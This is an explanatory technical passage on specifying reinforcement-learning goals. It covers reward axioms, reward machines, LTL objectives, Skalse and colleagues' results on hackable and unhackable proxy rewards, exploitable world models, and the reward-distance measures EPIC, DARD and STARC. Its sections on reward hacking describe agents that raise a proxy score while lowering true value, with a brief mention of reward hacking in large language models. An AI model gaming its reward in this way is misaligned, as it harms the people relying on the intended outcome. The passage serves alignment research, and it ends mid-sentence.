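If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes u(t followed by A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so the utility is a reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, as in an ordinary Markov reward.

The table applies the axioms to the goals above, and to the task of making one left and one right turn.

| Goal | What it breaks |
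|---|---|
| Reach the goal without any bad event | Only the constant discount factor |
| Serve the worse-served district as well as possible | Independence |
| Safety first, then parcels | Continuity |
| Maximise reward within a risk limit | Independence and continuity |
| Maximise the expected square root of the total | Temporal γ-indifference |
| One left turn and one right turn | Temporal γ-indifference |
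| Always be able to return | The assumption that preferences concern only histories |

Littman and colleagues' goal satisfies all five axioms. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the goal and set the discount factor to 0 after the goal or any bad state and to 1 elsewhere, so that nothing after the first bad state counts.

A risk limit violates independence because mixing a forbidden option with a safer one can bring the risk within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%. One option earns 10 points with a 2% risk, while staying in the depot earns nothing and carries no risk. The designer prefers the depot to the risky option. But an even mixture of the two earns 5 points on average with a 1% risk, so the designer prefers the mixture to the depot alone.

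With the square root, the strength of a preference depends on earlier winnings. After a win of 9 points, winning another 16 adds 2 to the utility instead of 4, and winning another 40 adds 4 instead of about 6.3. The first case would require γ(t) to be 0.5 and the second 0.63, so no single value fits both. One exception is the utility 1 − e^(−αG), where G is the undiscounted total and α is positive. It satisfies the axiom if no reward is negative, with γ(t) equal to e^(−αR) for a step with reward R. Skalse and Abate's theorem excludes it only because they keep the discount factor fixed.

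Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and is scored by its average total minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the random number always gives a total of 1 and scores 1, but the agent must remember that number. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom. The variance penalty also violates independence, because a guaranteed total of 1 beats a guaranteed total of 0, yet an even mixture of the two scores −0.25, which is worse than a guaranteed 0.

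The theorem doesn't settle whether every reasonable goal should satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that they exclude goals whose values a person cannot compare or measure on a single scale. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is debatable for virtues such as justice and mercy. A defender of the hypothesis can call a goal that breaks independence irrational, but a firm with such a goal, such as a 1% risk limit, still has to specify it.

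### Adding memory

Littman and colleagues' robot needs only one extra bit, which records whether it has entered a bad state. If it earns 1 for reaching the goal only when it has not entered a bad state, the first way is worth 0 and the second 0.64(1 − p), so the second is always better. Littman and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies only to the first bad event. With the rewards above, the size of the penalty needed would still depend on the environment, since it would have to exceed 0.34 when p is 0.3 and 7.2 when p is 0.9.

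*Reward Machines* (2020) develops this idea into a general way of writing rewards. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states, including a start state, and moves between them when specified events occur in the environment. In the version that *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) defines, each machine state has its own reward function, so the same step can earn different rewards at different times. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the agent picks up the mail, the machine moves to a second state, in which delivery earns a reward.

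The reward is Markov again if one treats each pair of environment state and machine state as a single state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that standard training algorithms then apply. A reward machine can also express the square-root goal for a short list of winnings. If it remembers earlier wins, it can give a reward of 2 for winning 16 points after a win of 9, and a reward of 4 for winning 16 points with no earlier win.

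The memory has to stay small, however, because the training algorithm must handle every combination of memory state and environment state. A machine that records which of 20 rooms the agent has visited needs 2^20 states, or about a million.

Memory also doesn't help express a goal that violates independence. A reward machine still gives each history a total reward and averages the totals, so a coin toss between two policies has the average of their values. For such goals, Skalse and Abate point to algorithms that handle several rewards without combining them into one. If the goal is a smooth function of the separate values, an algorithm can adjust the policy in the direction that increases this function. Modal goals still require working out what is possible from each state.

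### From a formula to an automaton

A designer can write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of building a machine by hand. Engineers originally used LTL to verify that systems behave correctly. Its formulas combine statements about the current state using "not", "and", "or", and the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". An infinite trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. For Littman and colleagues' robot, the formula is "no bad state until the goal".

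A program can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine that follows the trajectory and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. Littman and colleagues build it from the parts of the formula:

1. For a statement about the current state, the automaton accepts if the statement is true and rejects if it is false.
2. For "not", the accepting and rejecting states change places.
3. For "and", two automata run side by side. The pair accepts when both have accepted and rejects as soon as either rejects.
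4. For "A until B", where A and B are statements about the current state, the automaton accepts when B is true, rejects if A is false before then, and otherwise waits.

The robot's automaton therefore waits, accepts at the goal and rejects at any bad state. The reward is 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a policy's value then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, which is 0 for the first way and 1 − p for the second.

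### What an agent can't learn from finite data

Some formulas cannot be confirmed by any finite trajectory. An automaton for "always stay in a good state" can reject after a violation, but it can never accept, because a violation could still come later. Suppose one action keeps the agent in the good state with certainty and another fails on average once in 10,000 steps. Always taking the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1, and always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0, yet a thousand trials of each will usually show no difference.

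*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves how general this difficulty is. The paper considers algorithms that, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy within ε of the best. The number of samples they need may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

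The proof compares two environments with the same two actions. In the first environment, one action leads to the goal with probability p at each try and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen a move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in, so it needs at least

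log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. If δ is 0.1, that is about 160 samples when p is 0.01 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough for every environment. For any formula that no fixed number of steps decides, Yang and colleagues construct a similar pair.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to distant events. If the discount factor is 0.99, the reward at the goal is 1 and p is one in a million, even the right action is worth only about 0.0001. An agent that guesses wrongly is therefore still within a small ε of the best value, although its chance of satisfying the LTL formula is 0 instead of 1.

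Yang and colleagues list several ways around their result. The designer can set a deadline, accept whatever precision the algorithm achieves, or supply extra knowledge, such as the smallest transition probability in the environment. Littman and colleagues had already tried changing the logic so that each temporal operator has a small chance of expiring at every step. An "always" that expires without a violation counts as success, and an "until" that expires before the goal is reached counts as failure. If operators last 10 steps on average, the action that fails once in 10,000 steps satisfies "always stay in a good state" with probability of about 0.999. An agent can learn this version because rare failures barely lower the probability of success, but that may make it unsuitable for a safety requirement.

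### Comparing specification languages

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by the rankings of policies each can produce. None of the practical ones can produce every ranking.

| Way of specifying the goal | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|
| Markov rewards and reward machines | One in which a tiny change to a policy makes its value jump |
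| LTL | Three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment |
| Average reward in the long run | One that depends on differences only early in the task |
| Any score for whole trajectories, averaged | One that requires a probability of at least 0.5 and ignores any excess |

LTL has the second gap because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory and can therefore sort the three policies into at most two groups. But LTL can produce the jumps that reward machines cannot, as in the example of the action that fails once in 10,000 steps.

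The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone. It doesn't test how hard each kind of goal is to optimise, and the researchers suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Many methods that learn a reward from people's judgements still assume a Markov reward, so they can at best approximate the goals in this section. Skalse and Abate leave open how much true value such an approximation could lose in the worst case.

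## Unhackable rewards: when raising the proxy can never lower the true value

A Markov reward that only approximates the designer's goal can make a good agent worse. Skalse's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a chess program rewarded for winning pieces instead of games. Training may teach it to win pieces by taking risks that lose the game, even if it played well before. To rule this out, a designer could require that no change of policy raises the proxy value while lowering the true value. Whether a useful proxy can meet this requirement depends on whether the agent may choose its actions at random.

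### When two rewards conflict

Skalse and colleagues state the requirement relative to an environment and a set of policies. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's values under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward may be a strict preference under the other. The definition treats the two rewards alike, so it doesn't matter which one is the proxy.

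Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair that includes a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value. Neither case helps a designer much, because writing an equivalent proxy requires knowing the whole true ranking of policies, and a trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from. The interesting question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

One candidate for an unhackable proxy is a simplification, which turns at least one of the true reward's strict preferences into a tie and keeps all its other preferences and ties. Two simplifications of the same reward never conflict, but two rewards that share a simplification can. For example, if an agent chooses once among three actions, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 2) both simplify to (0, 0, 1), yet they rank the first two actions in opposite orders.

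An unhackable proxy doesn't prevent every loss of true value. If two policies score equally under the proxy, training may drift from the better one to the worse one. Skalse considers such drift much less worrying than a proxy that rewards the change.

### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each room has its own reward, and the robot's total reward is the sum for the rooms it cleans. The table lists the rewards in that order.

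| True reward | Proxy | Unhackable? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The first proxy leaves out the kitchen, which changes the difference in value between two sets of rooms by at most 1. Any two sets with different proxy values differ by at least 1 on the proxy, so the omission can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. The second proxy leaves out two rooms that are together worth more than the attic, so it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning those two rooms, even though the true value is lower.

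Only the third proxy is a simplification. It leaves out how much the rooms differ in importance, which removes some of the true reward's distinctions and adds none. The first proxy adds a distinction by ranking the attic above the kitchen, although the true reward ranks them equally.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that leaving details out is safe if all of them together matter less than any detail that remains. This rule is too permissive when the details are whole rooms. Suppose the true rewards are 10 for the attic, 9 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen matters far less than either other room, but the proxy ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, 10 to 9, when the true totals are 10 and 11. Omitting rewards is safe only if they add up to no more than the smallest gap between any two different proxy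 totals, which is 1 here. For more general changes to the reward, Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule, so the designer has to compare every pair of sets of rooms. Three rooms give 8 sets, and 20 rooms give about a million.

All of this assumes the robot's choice is deterministic. If the robot instead tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it averages 0.5 under both the true reward of 1, 1, 1 and the proxy of 1, 1, 0. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy value from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5, so the first row of the table no longer holds.

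### Why random choice rules out useful proxies

The same thing happens in a smaller case. An agent in a single state chooses once among three actions, with a discount factor of 0. The actions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 1, respectively.

| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Action one | 0 | 0 |
| Action two | 0 | 1 |
| Action three | 1 | 2 |
| Action three with probability 0.4, otherwise action one | 0.4 | 0.8 |

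The proxy and the true reward never rank any two of the three deterministic policies in opposite orders, and the proxy is a simplification of the true reward. But the mixed policy in the last row scores higher than action two on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The same happens at any probability between 0 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.01, the agent gains 0.01 on the proxy and loses 0.98 in true value.

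Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent on it. The set of all policies meets this condition, so when an agent may use any action probabilities, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is either equivalent to it or hackable.

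If an agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start and then stick to the choice, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies alike. If the rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every value from the worst to the best, so any other policy has the same value as one mixture under the first reward and one mixture under the second. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher value than the policy under one reward and a lower value under the other, which unhackability rules out. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so the rankings are identical. In the three-action case, consider mixtures that choose action three with some probability and action one otherwise. Action two matches the mixture with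 probability 50% under the true reward and the one with probability 0% under the proxy. The mixture with probability 25% is worth 0.25 on the proxy, above action two's 0, but 0.5 on the true reward, below action two's 1.

An agent that chooses each action from the current state alone can't remember the result of a coin toss, so the general theorem needs a geometric argument. Each policy is again a point given by its visit counts. Value is linear in these counts, so each reward's slices of equal value are flat and parallel. If a policy gives every action some probability in every state, small changes to those probabilities can move its point in any direction open to policies. If the two rewards' slices through that point are tilted relative to each other, there is a wedge above one slice and below the other. A nearby policy in the wedge is better under one reward and worse under the other,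 so the rewards are hackable. If the slices coincide at that point, they coincide everywhere, because each reward's slices are parallel. The two rewards then agree on every tie and rank the policies either identically or in exact reverse, and the reverse ranking is also hackable.

This proof depends on linearity. Skalse points out that functions of a single number can be unhackable without being equivalent. For example, a smooth curve that always rises and a step function that jumps once from 0 to 1 never rank two numbers in opposite orders, although the step function has many ties. The same is not true of rewards, because an agent can average over outcomes. Suppose three places have true rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and the designer's proxy labels the first "not good enough" (0) and the others "good enough" (1). Staying in the middle place has a true value of 0.4, while going to either end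 with equal probability has a true value of 0.55. The proxy values these options at 1 and 0.5, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Many of the policies in these examples are poor, but the theorem also applies when a designer cares only about policies whose value is within ε of the best, because the set of such policies contains an open set for every ε > 0. It also applies to policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, for a fixed δ < 1. Such policies arise when an agent mostly follows a fixed rule but occasionally explores.

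In the three-action case, suppose the agent takes action three 90% of the time and action two otherwise. If it switches to taking action three 92% of the time and action one otherwise, its proxy value rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and its true value falls from 1.90 to 1.84. Both policies are within 0.1 of the best proxy value, and both are nearly deterministic.

The corollary establishes that conflicts remain, but not how large they are. In this example, no conflict among policies within 0.1 of the best proxy value can lower the true value by as much as 0.1, compared with almost 1 among all policies. The same restriction does not prevent a large loss in the delivery robot example. Suppose the robot takes the main road 98% of the time and the back road otherwise, for a value of 9.92 under both rewards. If it changes to the main road 70% of the time and the school yard otherwise, the proxy value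 rises to 9.94 and the true value falls to −8. Both policies are within 0.1 of the best proxy value. A tight tolerance therefore limits the damage only if no harmful choice has a proxy value close to the best.

On infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, a proxy may or may not conflict with the true reward. The three-action proxy causes no conflict on the set made up of action three and all mixtures of actions one and two, but it does on the set made up of action two and all mixtures of actions one and three. Skalse and colleagues give examples of both kinds but have no general rule for such sets.

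### What finite sets of policies allow

For any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. To find the partner, they gradually change the reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Along the way, a strict preference must reverse, and just before it reverses it becomes a tie. The reward at the first such tie is the partner. In the three-action case, one could start from (0, 1, 2) and lower the reward for action two. At (0, 0, 2), actions one and two tie, and lowering the reward further would make it conflict with the original.

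Their theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line. With only two policies, a reward can prefer the first, prefer the second or tie them, so two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or conflict. Adding a policy whose visit counts are halfway between the two doesn't help, because its value is also halfway between theirs under every reward. The original proof gradually changes a reward into its negative while avoiding all trivial rewards. This is impossible when the policies lie on a line, because a tie between any two of them is a tie between all of them. The 2026 paper describes the gap as a minor oversight. For the set of all deterministic policies, it matters only if the environment has a single state and two actions.

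As a finite set of policies becomes finer, the unhackable proxies get closer to the true reward. A guarantee for finite sets is therefore less useful for real agents than it may seem, even though a computer stores probabilities to a limited number of digits. Suppose actions one and three keep their true rewards of 0 and 2, and the designer may change only the reward for action two, whose true value is 1.

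| Probabilities the agent can use | Rewards for action two that cause no conflict |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any | 1 |

When probabilities are multiples of 0.1, the lower limit on the proxy reward for action two is 8/9. One policy takes action two with probability 0.9 and otherwise action one, for a true value of 0.9. Another takes action three with probability 0.4 and otherwise action one, for a true value of 0.8. If the proxy reward for action two is below 8/9, the proxy ranks the second policy above the first. The existence theorem still holds for a set of a trillion finely spaced policies, but any unhackable proxy on that set must be nearly a copy of the true reward.

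### Testing for simplifications

A finite set of policies always allows an unhackable partner, apart from the exception just described, but it doesn't always allow a non-trivial simplification. Skalse and colleagues give a test:

1. Group the policies that have equal value under the true reward.
2. Within each group, take the differences between the policies' visit counts.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, and call this number d.
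4. Count the independent directions in which visit counts differ across the whole set, and call this number D.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when d is at most D − 2. A simplification must keep the existing ties, so its value can't change in any of the d tied directions, which leaves D − d independent ways to vary the reward. One of these only multiplies the reward by a constant, which creates no new ties unless the constant is zero. A second is needed to make another pair of policies tie without making all of them tie.

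For the cleaning robot, with one reward per room, D is 3. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, no two sets of rooms have the same total, so d is 0 and simplifications exist. If every room is worth 1, exchanging one room for another never changes the value, and there are two independent exchanges, so d is 2 and no non-trivial simplification exists. With these equal rewards, the proxy that left out the kitchen could be unhackable only because it broke a tie.

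Skalse and colleagues instead define D as the number of independent visit-count vectors, which is one higher than the number of directions in which the vectors differ. Their proof and main example both require the smaller number. This correction also affects one of their corollaries, that a reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever there are at least two policies and no two of them tie. The corollary fails for exactly two policies, because the only possible simplification is to tie them, which is trivial.

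The main example is the task with two states and two actions in which reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings. Call the states A and B. The four deterministic policies are to stay put, to switch at every step, to head for A and to head for B. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a random start, their visit counts imply that under every reward

2J(head for A) + 2J(head for B) = 3J(stay) + J(switch).

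This equation accounts for all the missing orderings. The policies that head for A and B can't both be better than the other two, because the left side would then be larger than the right. Similarly, they can't both be worse. That excludes eight orderings. The equation also puts the average of the two heading policies a quarter of the way from "stay" to "switch". If the order from worst to best were "stay", one heading policy, "switch", then the other heading policy, that average would be more than halfway from "stay" to "switch". This excludes two orderings and their reversals, which makes four more.

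The equation also limits which policies can be tied. One possible ordering, from worst to best, is heading for A, staying, heading for B and switching. A reward of 0 for staying in A, 3 for switching to B, 2 for switching to A and 1 for staying in B gives these policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5, so it ties the bottom two. Another reward ties the top two. But tying the middle two forces all four to be equal, so a designer can't drop the middle distinction alone, which isn't obvious from the ordering.

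Skalse and colleagues released software that performs this enumeration. Given an environment and a list of policies, it finds every ordering of the policies that some reward produces, the non-trivial simplifications of each ordering, and rewards that represent them. It is suited to very small examples, since even the cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies have 40,320 strict orderings.

### The right reward in the wrong model

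So far the environment has been the same for both rewards. But many agents train in a simulation or plan with a learned model of the world, and an error in the model can also reverse a preference between policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this in the same way as hackability: two sets of transition probabilities are exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy has a strictly higher expected return than another under the first set and a strictly lower one under the second.

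For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for every step in a good state. One action always keeps it there. The other has a 1% chance at each step of moving it permanently to a state where it earns nothing. The model swaps the two actions' transition probabilities, so its predictions are off by only one percentage point for either action, and the reward is exactly right. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the safe action is worth 10 and always choosing the risky one about 9.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 100 and about 50. In both cases, the values calculated from the model are the wrong way round.

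The paper proves that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem resembles the one for rewards, but the earlier proof does not carry over because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which changing a policy's action probabilities raises value fastest under each model. If the two directions differ at any policy, some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. If they agree throughout an open set, the models rank all policies alike, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities and so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The same argument works for two rewards in one environment and gives a second proof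 of Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no guarantee that a useful unexploitable model exists. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that every transition model ranks in the same order. No two models can differ without conflicting, because they all give the same ranking, but an agent limited to those policies would therefore be safe with any model. The paper leaves open when a finite set allows models that differ without conflicting.

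It also bounds how serious a reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let h be 1/(1 − γ), and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states. Two policies can't be ranked in opposite orders with both gaps larger than

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

With an error of 1%, the bound is about 0.83 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. The example with the swapped actions reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter general bound is possible, though the reversal in particular cases may be well below it. In two three-state examples in the paper, the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.8 and 8.5.

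### Policies that training never reaches

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a conflict between any two policies makes a reward hackable, even if no training run would encounter that pair. A policy with a low proxy value and an enormous true value makes a reward hackable, as does the reverse, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change and then abandon it for one that cleans dishes better.

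They reply that this applies only to complicated behaviour. Early in training, an agent can easily come across simple behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value. The designer then sees good results, trusts the proxy and lets training continue past the point where the true value falls. Because training is unpredictable, they prefer to assume nothing about its path.

The three-action case shows how much the path training takes matters. For two policies drawn uniformly at random from all possible mixtures, the proxy gives the wrong order one time in six. But if training adjusts the action probabilities directly, always in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it moves probability to action three, taking it equally from the other two as long as both have some left, and the true value never falls.

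Many algorithms instead learn by adjusting a score for each action, and convert the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. Suppose the agent initially takes action two 90% of the time, action one 9% and action three 1%. Training lowers the score of action two most, because the agent takes it most often and gets no proxy reward for it. Action one therefore gains probability along with action three. In a calculation with very small steps, the true value falls from 0.92 to about 0.89 before climbing towards 2, while the proxy value rises throughout. The same proxy causes no such temporary loss under the other method, and the loss would matter only if someone deployed the agent partly trained.

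*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies paths through policy space controlled by a single setting, such as how strongly a system favours outputs with high proxy scores. Under general conditions, as the setting increases, the true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A designer who can measure true value along such a path therefore has at most one turning point to find, though the theorem alone does not give its location.

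Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax their definition. One is to ignore conflicts in which the true values differ by less than some tolerance. The other is to weigh conflicts by how likely training is to encounter them, which requires the assumptions about training that they wanted to avoid. Other definitions compare the trained policy only with a reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes these as less strict. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice with some care, which is consistent with their theorem, but METR's difficulty in scoring GPT-5.6 Sol four years later suggests that more care is now needed.

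### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues argue that their theorem undermines designers' common hope of giving an agent a narrow task, such as cleaning a house, without describing everything else that people care about. If the true reward reflects people's broad values and the proxy covers only the task, neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent, so the pair is hackable. A reward function would have to encode broad values or risk being hacked, and they think encoding those values may be intractable.

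Taken alone, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies conflicts, and that pair might be as harmless as the dishwasher that forgoes solving climate change. The cleaning robot example gives a better reason for concern because it doesn't depend on random choice or remote possibilities. In that example, leaving things out of the proxy was safe only if they were worth no more in total than the smallest difference the proxy captured. A cleaning reward leaves out the furniture, the cat and the people in the house, which are worth far more than the difference between a clean kitchen and a dirty one. A conflict therefore arises if any policy cleans slightly better by harming one of them, and a capable robot has many such policies. Limiting what the robot can do would help, since the definition counts only policies in the set under consideration.

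Skalse and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions. They list alternatives that rely less on maximising a reward, including imitating people, placing constraints on the agent, and using quantilizers, which choose at random from the top portion of the options instead of taking the best one. For rewards learned from human judgements, which they consider almost certainly hackable, they advise using the reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. That validation has to judge the policy by something other than the reward used to train it.

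## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If an agent may use any action probabilities, a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always conflicts with it somewhere. The resulting loss of true value can be negligible or disastrous. A designer who can't write an equivalent proxy therefore needs to know how close the proxy is to the true reward, and how much true value an agent could lose by optimising the proxy. Researchers usually measure the loss as regret, the true value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one.

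### Why comparing entry by entry misleads

The obvious measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. This distance can be large even when two reward functions differ only by harmless potential shaping. In the two-state example, it is about 6.8.

A small distance can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent can finish a task at any time for a reward of 1, or wait for a reward of 0, with a discount factor of 0.99. The proxy is correct except that it gives 0.02 for each step of waiting. Waiting forever then earns 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 under the proxy, so the policy that is optimal for the proxy never finishes the task and earns no true reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Multiplying any non-trivial reward by a tiny positive number produces a reward that is almost identical to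 its own negative entry by entry, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

Once the scale and the discount factor are fixed, limiting the size of the errors does limit the loss. If each entry is wrong by at most δ, each policy's value is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy with an equal or higher proxy value can then lose at most twice that amount, because the proxy may overestimate the new policy's value and underestimate the old one's. In the waiting example, the limit is 4 and the actual loss is 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require every entry to be correct to within 0.0005.

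### EPIC: remove the shaping, then compare

Modern distances ignore harmless differences between reward functions. They first convert each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. They then divide each canonical form by its size, so that scale doesn't matter, and measure the difference between the results.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

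C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from distributions that the designer chooses. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The −γΦ(s′) in the second term and the +Φ(s) in the third cancel this addition. The fourth term cancels the remaining averages. The table applies the formula to the two-state example, with all states and actions equally likely.

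| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −5 | 0.75 |
| Stay in B | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Switch from B to A | 3 | 7 | −0.75 |

The canonical form is also easier to read than either reward, since it is positive for steps that end in B and negative for steps that end in A.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Changing the original reward for switching from B to A from 3 to −7 would produce a reward function at a distance of about 0.43 from the original.

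Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under R₁ of following a policy that is optimal for R₂ is at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the first reward. K reflects how well the coverage distribution represents the steps that matter. If an optimal policy for either reward takes some step with probability 0.5 at some moment, but the step makes up only 1% of the coverage distribution, K must be at least 50. The bound shrinks to zero with the distance, but it can be very loose. For the reward with the −7, it is above 200 if coverage is uniform, although no policy in that environment can lose more than 3.

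The formula leaves out the transition probabilities by design. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In training, the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. Observing only the trained agent would miss the error, but EPIC compares the rewards for all three states. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. When the agent can slip, only one of the rewards makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile.

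### DARD: avoid impossible steps

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it needs rewards for steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written formula may give a sensible number for such a step, but a reward that a neural network learned from real data probably won't, because the data contained nothing like it.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

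C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state reachable from s by action A, and S″ is one reachable from s′ by A. Shaping still cancels, and the last step is the same as in EPIC. Only the final term can still include impossible transitions, because it pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues argue that these transitions are at least close to possible ones.

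One experiment compared two distances, DARD and EPIC, on a reward that was correct for possible steps and random for all others. In a task of steering between bouncing balls, DARD gave a distance of 0 from the true reward and EPIC gave about 0.64. Agents trained on this reward did at least as well as agents trained on the true one.

DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. It also works badly if all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step and its reward is its distance from the goal. Small errors in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences in reward between steps.

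### STARC: bounds from above and below

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not the other harmless change, redistributing reward among the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, that remove both. One of their canonical forms is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the next states that action a can lead to, and V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy. Any policy will do, provided one uses the same policy for both rewards. Each entry is the gain from taking an action once and then returning to the fixed policy. If that policy is "always stay", the two-state reward has a V of 0 in A and 6 in B. The canonical form is then 3 for switching to B, −3 for switching to A and 0 for staying, and the shaped version gives the same numbers.

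The next step is to divide by a norm, a measure of size such as the square root of the sum of squares. The last step is to measure the difference between the results. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment.

Skalse and colleagues ask for two properties. With R₁ as the true reward and R₂ as the proxy, a distance d bounds worst-case regret from above if there is a constant U such that

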